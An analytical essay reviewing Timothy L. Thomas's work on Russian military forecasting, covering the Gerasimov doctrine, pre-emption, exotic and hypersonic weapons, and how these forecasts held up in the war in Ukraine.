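# Timothy L. Thomas on Russian forecasts of future war and new military technology

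## Timothy Thomas and his Russian sources

Timothy L. Thomas is an American analyst who has spent much of his career reading what Russian officers write for one another. He was a US Army officer and Soviet specialist, then a senior analyst at the Army's Foreign Military Studies Office at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, which studies foreign armed forces through their open publications. He later wrote for the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government. His main sponsors there were US European Command, which directs American forces in Europe, and the Army's Futures and Concepts Center.

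The Russian armed forces treat predicting war as a branch of scholarship. Foresight is one of the duties of the General Staff, which plans for the forces as a whole, and serving and retired officers argue about future war in professional journals open to outsiders. Thomas's main work on these arguments is *Russian Forecasts of Future War* (2019), which has about nine pages of text and 55 notes.

Thomas's paper appeared as a MITRE report, a journal article and a book chapter, so citing all three as separate sources counts the same work three times. The MITRE report has a byline dated November 2018, a cover dated January 2019, and a copyright held by Army University Press, which publishes the journal *Military Review*. The journal printed the article in its May-June 2019 issue, on pages 84 to 93, according to a reference in *Visions of Future Warfare in Russian Military Publications* by Wawrzeniuk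 and Göransson (2021), two scholars at the Swedish Defence University. The findings they cite from the printed version match the MITRE conclusions, down to the phrase about ending a war before it begins. In August 2019 Thomas reused the paper as chapter ten of a book, *Russian Military Thought* (2019). All three versions predate the full-scale invasion of Ukraine by about three years.

In a monograph on how Russian military thought is built, Thomas (2016) sorted his sources into defence ministry officials, two sets of theorists who had long dominated the journals, and other individual and group authors. *General Staff Chief Valery Gerasimov* (2019) is about the general who became head of the General Staff in 2012. *Russian Military Art and Advanced Weaponry* (2020) covers newer weapons and ideas about their use. *The Chekinov-Bogdanov Commentaries of 2010-2017* (2020) is about a reserve colonel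 and a retired lieutenant-general whose joint articles did much to shape Western ideas of how Russia fights. *Russia's Conduct of War* (2021) condenses much of this material into sections of three or four pages and also covers hypersonic missiles, space, robots and artificial intelligence.

### How Thomas works

Thomas summarizes an article's argument in a paragraph or two and quotes a sentence that makes the main point. The main part of the 2019 paper covers ten authors this way, roughly by year from 2012 to 2018. Most of the material comes from *Military Thought*, the *Journal of the Academy of Military Science* and *Army Journal*. Harold Orenstein, a translator in Leavenworth, put four of the pieces into English. An American staff officer who knows no Russian can therefore read the theorists' own wording in translation, with page numbers.

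He also tries to avoid Western vocabulary. In the foreword to *Russian Military Thought* he warns against "mirror-imaging", the assumption that Russian officers think in Western categories such as "hybrid war" (the mixing of military and non-military means) or the "grey zone" between peace and war. This warning seems right. For example, Aleksandr Bartosh, one of the Russian authors whom Wawrzeniuk and Göransson discuss, uses the word "hybrid" for what he believes the West is doing to Russia.

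One weakness of the method is that Thomas gives no rule for choosing his ten authors. Wawrzeniuk and Göransson, who explain how they picked their publications and years, report that their findings overlap with his on the shrinking role of nuclear weapons and the growing role of command systems, so his selection doesn't seem to have misled him there. But they also found overwhelming agreement among the Russian writers that Western ambitions will set off the next war. Thomas's paper gives this view little room, and its theorists come across as more concerned with how war will be fought than with grievances against the West.

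Vladimir Putin is a bigger gap. Thomas names two inputs to Russian forecasting, the president's direction and the military's study of trends, but sets the first aside because it "can only be surmised". The reason is honest, but it leaves out the man who decides whether there will be a war. Thomas does not quite keep to it either, since the same introduction surmises that Putin has a suspicious mind-set that finds threats everywhere. In the 2021 report he goes further and suggests that pre-emption may matter in Putin's thinking. He bases this on a remark about hitting first that he took from a book by the British author Keir Giles, although a few pages earlier he says he used only Russian sources. His notes also include *The Wall Street Journal*, the Associated Press and *Wired*.

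### Terms

The forecasts rely on a small stock of expressions, some of which look more familiar than they are.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | The organised study of how war, weapons, economies and enemy plans will develop, as a guide to planning |
| Forms and methods | Forms are organisations and types of operation; methods are weapons and the skill of using them |
| Initial period of war | The opening phase, in which forces already in place seek early objectives or prepare the way for the main forces |
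| Correlation of forces | A comparison of the strength of two sides, from which planners work out what they need to win |
| Weapons based on new physical principles | A Russian category for weapons that work by unfamiliar physical effects, such as lasers, electromagnetic pulses and infrasound (sound too low to hear) |
| Information superiority | Being better able than the enemy to gather, use and protect information, and to deny it to him |
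| Noncontact war | War that long-range precision strikes and information attacks decide, without large ground forces meeting |
| Reconnaissance-strike system | Sensors, command links and weapons that work together, so that a force can find a target and hit it quickly |
| Hypersonic weapon | A manoeuvring missile or glide vehicle that flies at five times the speed of sound or faster |

In the 2019 paper, Thomas explains "forms" as organisations and types of operation, but the summary of *Russian Military Thought* on MITRE's website mentions only organisations. Yet the forms of military operations listed by G. A. Naletov, one of his Russian sources, range from war and armed conflict down to strikes and battles. A Russian officer who calls for new forms may well want a new kind of operation rather than new units.

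The other is the initial period of war, where Thomas's paraphrase differs from his source. In 2019 he reported that a 2012 article by S. G. Chekinov and S. A. Bogdanov defined the period as operations "conducted before the start of war". In 2021 he quoted the definition itself, from the same page of the same article. There, the forces are "deployed before the start of the war", but the states doing the fighting are already at war. An intelligence officer would watch for different things under each version, because under the paraphrase the initial period could be under way in peacetime without anyone knowing. Chekinov and Bogdanov do expect information attacks and reconnaissance in peacetime, so Thomas did not invent the idea. But their definition doesn't include it, so the quotation is a better guide than the paraphrase where Thomas provides one.

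### Three kinds of claim

A sentence in Thomas may describe what a Russian author wrote, what the General Staff has adopted in plans, exercises or orders, or what Russia can do. Claims about what Russia can do need evidence from a test, a deployment or use in combat. Thomas doesn't label which kind of claim he is making, though he usually flags his own inferences with "perhaps", "implies" or "appears".

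Even an article in a serious journal may not reflect military plans. Wawrzeniuk and Göransson call *Military Thought* and the *Journal of the Academy of Military Science* flagship journals of the defence ministry, but they warn that visions of future war do not necessarily change military decisions, because political rivalries, old habits, old equipment and the interests of the arms industry get in the way. The journals also print a wide range of material, which is another reason for caution. In 2018 the *Journal of the Academy of Military Science* carried Gerasimov's address on future war. In its next issue, two researchers from the General Staff's own academy argued that an "ecological lobby" led by Greenpeace was being used to stifle scientific development, and that the world's poor might soon be declared not human so that wars could kill them off. Appearing in the same journal as Gerasimov's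 address does not make the second article a staff plan.

In a 2017 article, Yuriy Lastochkin, the general in charge of Russia's electronic warfare troops, and three co-authors recommended that those troops give priority to methods of disorganising enemy command. This was only a proposal, though Lastochkin was unusually well placed to make it. Then, during the exercise Vostok-2018, the troops practised a massed electronic strike on a scale they had not tried before, according to a Russian press report that Thomas cites. The exercise is evidence that the idea had reached the people who train the force, but it doesn't show whether the jamming would work against an enemy trying to stop it.

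In the conclusion of his 2019 paper, Thomas writes that an "entire host" of weaponry is "apparently under development", and gives as examples ecological weapons, ultrasonic weapons and weapons based on new physical principles. "Ultrasonic" is probably a slip, since the paper mentions such weapons nowhere else and its Russian sources wrote about infrasonic ones. The ecological weapons come from theorists. Naletov, in 2012, thought it was time to broaden the arsenal and offered a long list that included climate and ozone weapons. Chekinov and Bogdanov wrote in 2015 that unconventional arms might cause earthquakes or typhoons. As Thomas reports them, neither article mentions a programme, a budget or a trial.

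One statement in the paper is stronger. Gerasimov told the Academy of Military Science in 2018 that Russian scientists were developing weapons based on new physical principles to use against drones. He was in a position to know, and he was talking about work in progress. So "apparently under development" has some support for anti-drone weapons, and none that Thomas supplies for typhoons. (A reader who wants to check the speech should look in the journal's second issue of 2018. The note in the 2019 paper gives the year as 2017, and Thomas's later report corrects it.)

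By contrast, in October 2020 Gerasimov reported to Putin that a Tsirkon hypersonic missile had flown 450 kilometres at eight times the speed of sound, and Russia released a video of the launch. The officially reported flight is evidence about an existing weapon, although one flight does not show that Russia had a working arsenal.

By 2021 Thomas was raising this sort of doubt himself about Skiff, a missile that would reportedly lie on the seabed until someone ordered a launch. He left open whether it was real or a story meant to intimidate. That question is worth asking about any weapon known only from reports, because a government that wants to deter its enemies benefits if they believe in the weapon, whether or not it works. In 2026 RBC-Ukraine reported, citing NATO sources, that a Russian support ship and the submarine Sarov could be used to install missile silos on the seabed. This makes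 such a programme somewhat more plausible, but the report covers only what the vessels could do, so the doubt remains.

### The "Gerasimov doctrine"

The best-known case of a journal article mistaken for policy is Gerasimov's. In early 2013, a few months into the job, he gave a speech to the Academy of Military Science and published a version of it in a Russian defence weekly. He argued that the line between war and peace was blurring, and that non-military measures now outnumbered military ones by four to one. A year later Russia seized Crimea with unmarked troops and a great deal of propaganda, and many Western readers began to read the article as the plan. Mark Galeotti, a British scholar of Russia, used the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine" in the title of his commentary on a translation of the article, and the phrase spread through newspapers and staff papers. In 2018 Galeotti apologised in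 print for coining it and wrote that no such doctrine existed.

There was some reason to take the article seriously. The chief of the General Staff wrote it, and what Russia did in Crimea resembled what he had described. But his main examples were the Arab Spring and Western interventions, so he was describing, at least in large part, what he thought Russia's opponents did. Forecasting is also a routine part of his job, and Russia's actual military doctrine is a separate public document that the president approves. People who called the article a doctrine treated an officer's view of Russia's opponents as Russia's own plan, and then used that plan to explain Russia's operation in Crimea.

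Thomas's wording is inconsistent about whether Gerasimov was describing current conflicts or predicting future ones. In the 2019 paper, Thomas has Gerasimov saying in 2013 that non-military means "would be used" four times as often as military ones. In *Russia's Conduct of War*, he writes in one passage that the same measures "are now being implemented" at that ratio and in another that they "will be conducted" at it. This turns a remark about current conflicts into a prediction, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for an intention.

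Thomas also gives the best reason not to treat the four-to-one ratio of non-military to military means as doctrine. He noticed that Gerasimov, in his 2018 address, hardly mentioned non-military means and used the phrase "comprehensive destruction" three times. If the ratio had been doctrine, it is odd that the head of the General Staff dropped it within five years. A Western staff that had planned around the ratio would have been ready for subversion and propaganda, but in February 2022 Russia sent armoured columns into Ukraine from several directions.

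## How Russian officers forecast a future war

Thomas describes Russian forecasting as a sequence of steps. The president tells the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff what to concentrate on. Planners then use current trends, such as scientific discoveries, to predict how a war might unfold, and adjust the result to circumstances such as a dispute over resources. They choose the forms and methods that these scenarios would require, then work out what correlation of forces would win the battles. Finally, they revise the forecast as science and politics change.

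Thomas assembled this sequence himself, and he says only that the process "appears dependent" on its inputs. In the 2016 monograph, he puts the comparison of the two sides earlier, when planners are working out what the future will look like. Both versions are probably right, since a staff has to compare the sides once to judge what kind of war is likely and again to see what it would need to win.

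The comparison is partly arithmetic, with Russian analysts assigning numerical values to combat potential and adding expert judgement, according to *Russian Assessments and Applications of the Correlation of Forces and Means* by RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon. The choice of methods changes the result. In 2019, four Russian authors whom Thomas cites proposed calculating the real strength of an enemy army formation, then lowering the figure according to how badly Russian attacks had disrupted its command. A planner who expects jamming to be effective can therefore calculate that he needs fewer tanks.

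### The nine types of forecast

The standard definition of forecasting comes from *Forecasting in Military Affairs*, a 1975 Soviet book by Yu. V. Chuyev and Yu. B. Mikhaylov. They defined it as the study of the military-political situation, the pattern of future war, the prospects for strategy, operational art and tactics, the quantity and quality of both sides' arms, the potential of the war economy, and the enemy's plans. Thomas thinks later authors have made only minor changes to this definition. Chuyev and Mikhaylov also listed nine types of forecasting, which Thomas sorts roughly as follows.

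| Subject | Types of forecasting |
|---|---|
| Political and scientific background | Political situation; economy; science and technology |
| Russia's own forces and their supply | Military-strategic; operational-tactical; military-economic; military-technical |
| The enemy | The enemy's situation |
| Both sides together | Military forecasting |

The last type has the same name as the whole subject, and Thomas guesses that it combines the others. The list is still useful for checking predictions about weapons. By its standard, a forecast of a new missile is incomplete unless it also covers whether the economy can produce the missile and what the enemy will have by then.

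S. P. Belokon, who appears to work with the General Staff's main operations directorate, outlined a more compact scheme in 2019. In it, planners forecast scenarios in three areas: the military-political situation, the strategic situation, and the nature of future conflicts. They then develop a response to each scenario, including the weapons and mobilisation resources the armed services would need. If the country lacks the means for that response, they make up the difference by adjusting strategic deterrence or using nonmilitary measures. This last step matters for a country that can't afford to prepare forces against every threat it lists, because it lets planners keep an alarming forecast without paying for all the forces it implies.

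### How far ahead, and how often

V. V. Kruglov, a reserve major general, gives the most specific figures. He wrote in 2016 that forecasting covers global changes over the next 20 to 30 years and threats to the country 30 to 50 years out. He also recommended a new forecast every three to six months, because weapons, methods and conditions in a theatre of war change often. Oddly, his threats lie further off than the global changes that would have to produce them. Official horizons are shorter. Monaghan (2021) reports in *How Russia Does Foresight* that the Defence Ministry counts anything beyond ten years as long term, and that the forecast of the Security Council, which coordinates strategic planning, runs to 2035.

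A revision every six months over 20 years makes 40 revisions, and one every three months over 30 years makes 120. Many of these would be useful, because planners could take account of an enemy's new missile test or a neighbour's change of government within months. But nobody can check in three months whether a prediction for 2046 was right, so the planners would learn very little about whether their method works. An assumption that the whole staff shares, for example that a neighbouring country will not resist for long, could survive all 120 revisions. Forces also change more slowly than forecasts. Gerasimov said in 2019 that the data for the 2021-2025 planning period were ready, and Kruglov's schedule would produce 10 to 20 new forecasts during that one plan.

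Thomas writes that Kruglov wants forecasts every few months "instead of 15 years", which he presents as the American schedule. He gives no source for a 15-year American cycle. The number seems to come from the start of the same chapter, where he writes that American planners look ahead to 2035 and then from 2035 to 2050. He has therefore compared how often one Russian general would like to update a forecast with how far ahead Americans look. The United States revises its plans much more often than every 15 years. Congress requires a new National Defense Strategy every four years, and Thomas mentions American adjustments to keep NATO properly manned. He adds that Gerasimov also implied a need for quicker updates, but in the remark he cites, Gerasimov discusses what forecasts are for and doesn't mention how often to make them.

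### The initial period and the case for striking first

Russian planners care so much about forecasting partly because they expect the opening of a war to decide it. Germany caught the Soviet army unprepared in June 1941, and in 2012 Putin said that Russia could not allow that tragedy to be repeated. Modern weapons add to this worry. Chekinov and Bogdanov warned in 2012 that an economy might not have time to adapt to the speed of a future conflict, whereas the Soviet Union had time to recover after 1941.

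General Makhmut Gareyev, a prominent theorist who advised Putin, wrote in 1985 that the initial period of a war might largely settle its outcome. In 2017 he told the military newspaper *Red Star* that operations now move so fast that troops will have to carry out scenarios and models prepared beforehand. In the same interview he called a "stereotyped and schematic approach" the greatest enemy of the art of war. These two positions are compatible only if the staff prepares many scenarios and commanders are free to drop one that doesn't fit the situation.

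This reasoning can easily lead to pre-emption. If the first blows may decide the war, and the victim has no time to recover, then waiting is dangerous. If the enemy also prepares covertly in peacetime, proof of his intentions may come too late. An officer who accepts both points will want to strike as soon as he is convinced that war is coming. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, describes Russian advocates of pre-emption who argue in just this way: if Moscow does not escalate first, the Americans will, and Russia will be unable to win back the initiative. In 2019 Gerasimov gave the idea official standing with his "strategy of active defence", which includes the pre-emptive neutralisation of threats. (Thomas also mentions a 2017 exercise in pre-empting a missile attack, but the article in his note dates from 2009, so it can't be evidence for that.)

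A diagram by General Vasily Burenok, a Russian theorist, shows how defence can become attack. *Russian Military Strategy* (Reach, Blanc and Geist, 2022) reproduces it from a 2009 article on war in the 2030s. In its sequence of "retaliatory actions", Russia discovers that the enemy is preparing massed missile strikes, then attacks the ships and submarines that carry the enemy's cruise missiles. The retaliation can therefore begin before the enemy has fired anything.

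Reach and his co-authors, who did their research in 2021, found little evidence that Russia, as the weaker side, planned to defend itself at first and wear NATO down, as they had expected. Russian planning for the initial period favoured pre-emption and the destruction of key targets, because Russian officers believed that NATO's long-range conventional weapons could do decisive damage at the outset. Reach and his co-authors doubt that such a war would end quickly. Hitler thought he could defeat the Soviet Union in weeks, and in both world wars the side with fewer resources counted on a quick victory and lost after years of fighting. They also note that Russia was improving its mobilisation system and seeking closer ties with China, which suggests that its leaders had doubts too.

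Pre-emption also depends heavily on correctly forecasting that the enemy is about to attack, because a mistaken forecast would lead Russia to start the war it feared.

### Gerasimov's 2018 speech

Gerasimov's 2018 address to the Academy of Military Science is a good example of the procedure because it moves from the state of the world to the manning of battalions. He began by saying that conflicts involved more participants, their scale was growing, and there was less time to prepare and fight them. From this he derived the features of a probable future war. Precision weapons and robots would be common, and attackers would give priority to destroying the economy and the system of state control. The fighting would involve space and the information sphere, and countering communications, reconnaissance and navigation would have a special role.

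He chose a method called "comprehensive destruction", in which all strike and fire weapons work as one system. The military districts had groupings from several services along each likely direction of attack, with reserves and air assault troops to reinforce them and cruise-missile carriers on every axis. Mobile command posts had new automated systems. Ground formations were to have two battalions of contract soldiers for every battalion of conscripts. He also called for territorial forces and a radar field around the country's perimeter. He expected conventional weapons to take over the main part of strategic deterrence from nuclear ones.

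In Thomas's account, Gerasimov's speech gives no figures for the strength of either side, so a reader cannot see how he got from the kind of war he expected to the size of the force. In November 2017 he had already told the Defence Ministry's leadership that precision missiles and better command systems were priorities. We can't tell from the speech whether an earlier forecast produced these priorities or the 2018 forecast justified purchases that the ministry wanted anyway.

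A year later, in 2019, Gerasimov added active defence and a "strategy of limited actions". This strategy drew on the war in Syria and meant sending a small, mobile, self-sufficient force abroad.

The war in Ukraine has since tested some of these forecasts. Much as the speech suggested, both armies have used drones on a huge scale, and Russia has bombarded the Ukrainian power grid. The prediction that wars would take less time did not hold for this one, which was in its fourth year by August 2025. That month CNA (2025), an American research organisation, published a study of the Russian military's unexpected failures to mount effective combined-arms offensives, keep control of the Black Sea, and dominate the air. A defender of the forecasters could cite the Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military Forecasting the Threat*, which treats Russia's initial performance as a departure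 from the way it meant to fight. That reasonably excuses the first weeks but is less convincing for failures that lasted years.

### Why forecasts go wrong

Kruglov returned to the subject in 2017 with a co-author, Lieutenant Colonel V. I. Yakupov, and they acknowledged the difficulties. Knowledge advances unevenly, so it is hard to say which country will make which discovery or what it will do for that country's army. They mentioned nanotechnology and other fields growing by some 35 per cent a year. Thomas doesn't report what they were measuring, but a small error in such a rate produces a large error in a long-range forecast. Something that grows by 35 per cent a year is about 400 times as large after 20 years, while at 30 per cent it is about 190 times as large.

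Kruglov and Yakupov also found it extremely hard to "analyze, consider, and formalize" nonmilitary means, such as economic pressure or subversion, which states use actively and often in secret. An analyst can assign a value for combat potential to a tank regiment much more easily than to a bribed minister or a television campaign. Planners risk leaving such means out of their calculations or inventing numbers for them.

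Even so, Kruglov and Yakupov demanded what Thomas paraphrases as "surefire" forecasts, because they considered it dangerous to start a conflict unless success was certain. That caution is sensible advice for politicians and would have prevented many wars, but ordering a staff to produce such forecasts is harmful, because no method can provide certainty about the things they had just called so hard to predict. Officers who must provide it will be tempted to hide their doubts. The demand also conflicts with pre-emption, which rewards acting before the evidence is complete. Kruglov and Yakupov themselves ruled out a large-scale war. That forecast has been right so far if they meant a war between great powers, but it was wrong within five years if they meant any large war.

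Monaghan also identifies institutional problems, including poor military-political modelling and a shortage of specialists in the Defence Ministry. He warns that Russian scenarios can fail to go beyond current trends or the outcomes politicians prefer, though he says Western scenarios can as well.

### RAND's forecasting study

Thomas left out the president's contribution and, with it, much of the politics. Reach, Demus and colleagues fill part of this gap in *Russian Military Forecasting and Analysis* (2022). They used a framework from Russian military science to assess how likely a future war is, what it would be like, and how Russia's military potential compares with that of its possible enemies. "Military potential" here means a state's whole capacity for war, including its politics, economy and science, so the comparison is much broader than Thomas's calculation of what would win a battle.

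Clint Reach, who led the study, explained the procedure in *The Rise of the Rest*, an article reprinted by New Kontinent. A law on strategic planning requires the forecasts. Analysts start with the global situation, add projections of weapons and force deployments, and then estimate the probability, character and theatre of a great-power war. Thomas describes the steps in the same order, but Reach also gives figures. According to a Russian forecast from 2018, American military potential will be 60 per cent greater than Russia's by 2040 if the United States continues to dominate the world, but only 20 per cent greater if a non-Western bloc around China, Russia and India gains power. Neither figure includes America's allies.

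The study found that Russian forecasters saw no sign that the United States or China intended to start a large-scale war, and it did not settle when Russia might strike first. Reach's later work with Blanc and Geist went further on pre-emption. The two findings are compatible because planners can believe that NATO does not intend to attack today and still prepare for a time when it has the means.

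Reach thinks such forecasts are useful less for their accuracy than for showing which future a government wants. He reads the invasion of Ukraine as an attempt to push the world towards the second scenario. By the summer of 2022, as he wrote in The National Interest's *The Rise of the Rest*, the invasion had made the American-led alliance more cohesive, used up many of Russia's long-range missiles, and brought controls on technology exports. Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO. The forecasters had warned that losing access to foreign technology would hold Russia back until 2040, and Putin's decision to invade made that danger worse.

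## What the forecasts say about new weapons and information warfare

The theorists in Thomas's 2019 paper expected a future war to be fought mainly with long-range precision strikes, electronic attack and new kinds of weapons. They disagreed about what role ground troops and nuclear weapons would then have.

### New physical principles

Thomas reproduces Naletov's 2012 list of weapons based on new physical principles. Its fourteen entries include lasers, particle beams, and "genetic" and "ethnic" weapons, which Thomas doesn't explain. The entry for nonlethal weapons covers mind-altering drugs, radio jamming, and chemicals or organisms that spoil materials. Armies have jammed radios for more than a century, so part of the list is neither new nor speculative. Naletov doesn't separate existing weapons from possible ones, but they can be roughly sorted using the Russian sources in Thomas's later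 reports.

| Weapon | What the Russian sources offer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Units, exercises and planning documents | In service |
| Lasers | Peresvet, a ground-based laser for blinding satellites, and Filin, a device that dazzles people up to two kilometres away | Exist, with little evidence of their effect in war |
| Sound and radio-frequency weapons | Ranges of about 60 metres for sound and 15 to 700 metres for radio waves | Plausible at short range |
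| Rain-making | Chemicals that bring on rain and slow an army down | Cloud seeding exists, but its results are hard to control |
| Earthquakes and tsunamis | A theory of how to trigger them | Speculation |
| Genetic and ethnic weapons | Names on a list | Speculation |
| Telepathy and telekinesis | A 2002 article that concedes they lack scientific confirmation | No evidence |

The earthquakes and typhoons that Chekinov and Bogdanov describe are meant to wreck an enemy's economy and stir up tension among his population. Thomas (2020), in *Advanced Weaponry and Russian Military Art of War*, explains that energy builds up where tectonic plates meet, so an attacker would need only a small impulse, or "trigger mechanism", to release it. Pumping waste water into deep wells has set off earthquakes in Oklahoma, but only after years of pumping. Nobody can say in advance when a given fault will slip,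 so a general couldn't plan around such a weapon. Typhoons are no easier to use. The United States tried for two decades to weaken hurricanes by seeding their clouds and never showed that it worked. Thomas objects only that smoke and aerosols, which the Russian authors include, are not new.

### Why information comes first

Chekinov and Bogdanov wrote in 2015 that information warfare would be the starting point of every action in a new type of war. A practical reason is that a cruise missile is useful only if someone finds a target, sends its position to the launcher and keeps the missile on course. An enemy can make the missile useless by preventing any one of these steps, without having to shoot it down.

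Major General Vladimir Slipchenko, one of Russia's most popular military writers, took this further in an article that *Army Journal* published in 2013, some years after his death. He thought that superiority in information, mobility and speed of reaction had to come before any other kind. In noncontact war, reconnaissance-strike systems would fight one another, and organisation, command and communications would matter more than numbers. I. N. Vorobyev described such an operation in a 2007 article that Thomas cites. The attacker first disrupts the enemy's intelligence to achieve surprise, then strikes under cover of jamming. Throughout the operation, the attacker stops the enemy from gathering and sharing information and feeds it false reports.

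Russian writers use "information" to cover people's thoughts as well as computer data. P. A. Doulnev and V. I. Orlyansky wrote in 2015 that the goal was to bring an enemy to the verge of defeat at the start of hostilities. The means would include psychological warfare, economic havoc and attacks on infrastructure.

A plan that needs a virus, an agent and a missile to work on the same morning is fragile because their timing is hard to coordinate. A former official of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, made the point about timing in *The Intellectual Failures Behind Russia's Bungled Invasion*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank. Artillery fires soon after someone requests it, with fairly predictable results, but agents and cyber tools take a long time to prepare, and the enemy may have found them without the attacker knowing.

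V. A. Kiselev, a professor at Russia's Combined Arms Academy, made the most far-reaching forecast about psychological warfare. In 2017 he described "behavioral wars" as the weapons of tomorrow. People acquire habits from their social group, their past and their culture, and an attacker would exploit a habit outside the situation that formed it. For example, people learn to obey emergency alerts on their phones because the alerts protect them. An enemy could send a false alert to fill the roads just when an army needed to use them.

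The idea is plausible in that modest form, and fraudsters already work this way. But Kiselev wrote of manipulating whole "behavior algorithms", and Thomas reports no test of the idea and no method for finding such algorithms in a population. Kiselev also predicted feedback between "Psywars" and "Neurowars" without explaining either term.

### Hypersonic missiles

Thomas mentions hypersonic weapons once in his 2019 paper, in a clause about Gerasimov's hopes for conventional deterrence. Two years later he gave them a four-page chapter. Putin had announced several hypersonic weapons in March 2018, eight months before Thomas finished the 2019 paper, but most of the theorists Thomas cites wrote before the announcement.

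The theorists listed climate and ozone weapons, but Thomas's summaries of their forecasts oddly leave out the Avangard glide vehicle, a new weapon that Russia was actually building. Its designer, Gerbert Yefremov, says he first proposed it in 1985. Secrecy may be part of the reason for the omission, as Yefremov's own name was secret until 2020.

The 2021 chapter deals mainly with three weapons:

- Avangard rides on an intercontinental missile, separates from it and glides along the edge of the atmosphere at more than 20 times the speed of sound.
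- Kinzhal flies from a MiG-31 fighter and can reach command centres and military sites up to 2,000 kilometres away.
- Tsirkon is a cruise missile for ships and submarines. Putin gave its range as 1,000 kilometres and its speed as Mach 9, or nine times the speed of sound.

Gerasimov reported that in the October 2020 test, the Tsirkon missile flew 450 kilometres in 4.5 minutes at Mach 8. If the distance and time are right, Mach 8 must be the peak speed, because the average works out at only 6,000 kilometres an hour. That is about Mach 4.9 using Thomas's figure of 1,220 kilometres an hour for the speed of sound. Sound travels more slowly in the cold air at 28 kilometres, the missile's greatest height, but even there the average would be only about Mach 5.5.

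Thomas wrote that the test settled many of the arguments about Tsirkon. But the missile flew less than half the range Putin had claimed, and the test doesn't show that it can hit a moving aircraft carrier whose escorts are trying to shoot it down.

### Ground troops and nuclear weapons

Slipchenko made the boldest prediction about armies, writing in a 2001 book that noncontact war would make groupings of ground troops unnecessary. Of the old elements of battle (fire, strike and manoeuvre), only the precision strike would remain.

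Kiselev treated war without ground troops as only one type of war. In another, precision weapons opened the way for armies to seize territory, and in a third, irregular forces or private military companies did the fighting. Aleksandr Serzhantov, a deputy head of the General Staff's academy, said in 2019 that ground troops were still needed. He expected commanders to mass weapons at the decisive point instead of moving troops there, but he also wanted new methods for turning a contactless war into a contact one.

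How well Slipchenko's forecast fits a war depends largely on the attacker's aim. It fits a campaign like NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, which was meant to make a government change its policy. It fits less well when a state wants to keep another country's land, because that requires soldiers on the ground.

Chekinov and Bogdanov expected nuclear weapons to become less significant, and Slipchenko thought their influence might disappear altogether. Lieutenant General Viktor Vinogradov, however, warned in 2013 that a surprise opening attack, perhaps with weapons based on new physical principles, could quickly move a war towards the use of weapons of mass destruction. These views can be reconciled. If conventional weapons can do what once required nuclear ones, an attacker has less need of nuclear weapons, but a defender who loses his command centres in the first week has more reason to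 use them.

Thomas drew three main conclusions from all this in 2019:

1. Planning for the initial period of war has to be complete in peacetime, with specific scenarios.
2. Information technology could end a war before it begins, for example by knocking out command centres.
3. The destructive power of conventional weapons could quickly turn leaders to weapons of mass destruction. He thought this was perhaps the most important point.

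Thomas's conclusion about planning has broad support among the theorists he summarizes, but the other two have less and do not represent a common view among Russian theorists. In Thomas's summaries, no theorist says that an information attack could end a war before it begins. Doulnev and Orlyansky come closest with their phrase "verge of defeat", while Chekinov and Bogdanov expected the opening period alone to last at least a month against a competent enemy. The warning about weapons of mass destruction comes from Vinogradov, whereas Naletov, Gerasimov, and Chekinov and Bogdanov all expected nuclear weapons to have a smaller role.

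### The record in Ukraine

Russia tried for a decisive opening in February 2022 and failed. The state news agency RIA Novosti accidentally published an article from which Johnson (2022) infers that Putin meant to secure Kyiv in two days. According to Re:Russia, an analysis website, the plan counted on Ukrainians believing in Russia's strength and giving up. Russia had no backup plan, and no single commander led the invading forces.

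Clark (2025), in the Institute for the Study of War's report *The Russian Military*, finds that Russian officers had expected fluid battles with open flanks and broadly did not foresee a long positional war. The opening of the war did matter, but it mostly hurt Russia, which invaded with over a hundred improvised battalion groups instead of full-strength brigades. Clark thinks this left Russia with a weakened force well into 2023 and even 2024.

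Engelsberg Ideas' *Russia digging in for a long war with the West* mentions Russian warnings about Ukraine's air defences, its likely resistance and the scale of Western support, and describes a Russian tradition that favours wearing an enemy down. Gerasimov himself had cited Georgii Isserson, a Soviet theorist who doubted that one quick strike could crush an enemy. Thomas's 2019 paper barely covers this tradition, which makes Russian thought look more committed to quick victory than it was.

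Russia began with an information attack, as the theorists had predicted. Western governments say it hacked the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's forces used, about an hour before the invasion. But Ukraine's government kept talking to its people and its army kept fighting. Later, drones and other sensors let both sides see most of what moved near the front. Clark credits Russian thinkers with foreseeing this largely transparent battlefield, although they had hoped Russia would have information superiority.

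Electronic warfare has been as important as the forecasts said. Russian jamming has thrown American satellite-guided shells off target and brought down many drones. But electronic warfare has not decided "the fate of all military operations", as General Lastochkin promised in 2018, because the other side adapts. Both armies now fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect.

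The record on precision strikes is mixed. Clark says the war has confirmed their importance but that Russia used them poorly, and CNA concludes that Russia's strike campaign failed to break Ukraine's will. Some of the best evidence for the forecasts comes from Russia's losses in the Black Sea, where Ukraine, which has no traditional navy, used precision missiles and uncrewed boats to sink many warships and deny Russia control of the sea.

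Hypersonic missiles have done damage, but they can be stopped. In May 2023 an American-made Patriot air defence system shot down a Russian Kinzhal over Kyiv, though one interception doesn't mean a city is safe from them.

Serzhantov was right about ground troops and Slipchenko was wrong. By 2025 Russia was attacking with small assault groups that took heavy casualties for limited gains. Clark does see a limited form of noncontact war at the tactical level, where drones do much of the killing. This has put infantry in more danger, but they are still needed.

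There is no credible report of an induced earthquake or typhoon. In May 2022 a Russian deputy prime minister said that a new laser was burning up drones in Ukraine, but American officials saw no sign of it. The closest match to the forecasts of exotic weapons is much cruder. Russian authors wrote in 2011 that nonlethal weapons would work best against troops hiding in buildings, and in May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using riot-control gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian soldiers, probably to drive them out of fortified positions. Russia denied the accusation. The rapid turn to nuclear weapons that Vinogradov warned of did not happen, although a war against NATO would be a harder test of his warning.

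### Preparing for the wrong war

Tracey German, a professor at King's College London, also works from Russian military publications. In *Russia and the Changing Character of Conflict* (2023), German argues that an army that expects high-tech strikes and information attacks to bring quick political results risks preparing for the wrong war. Morale, the will to fight and ordinary friction can turn a war planned to be short into one of attrition.

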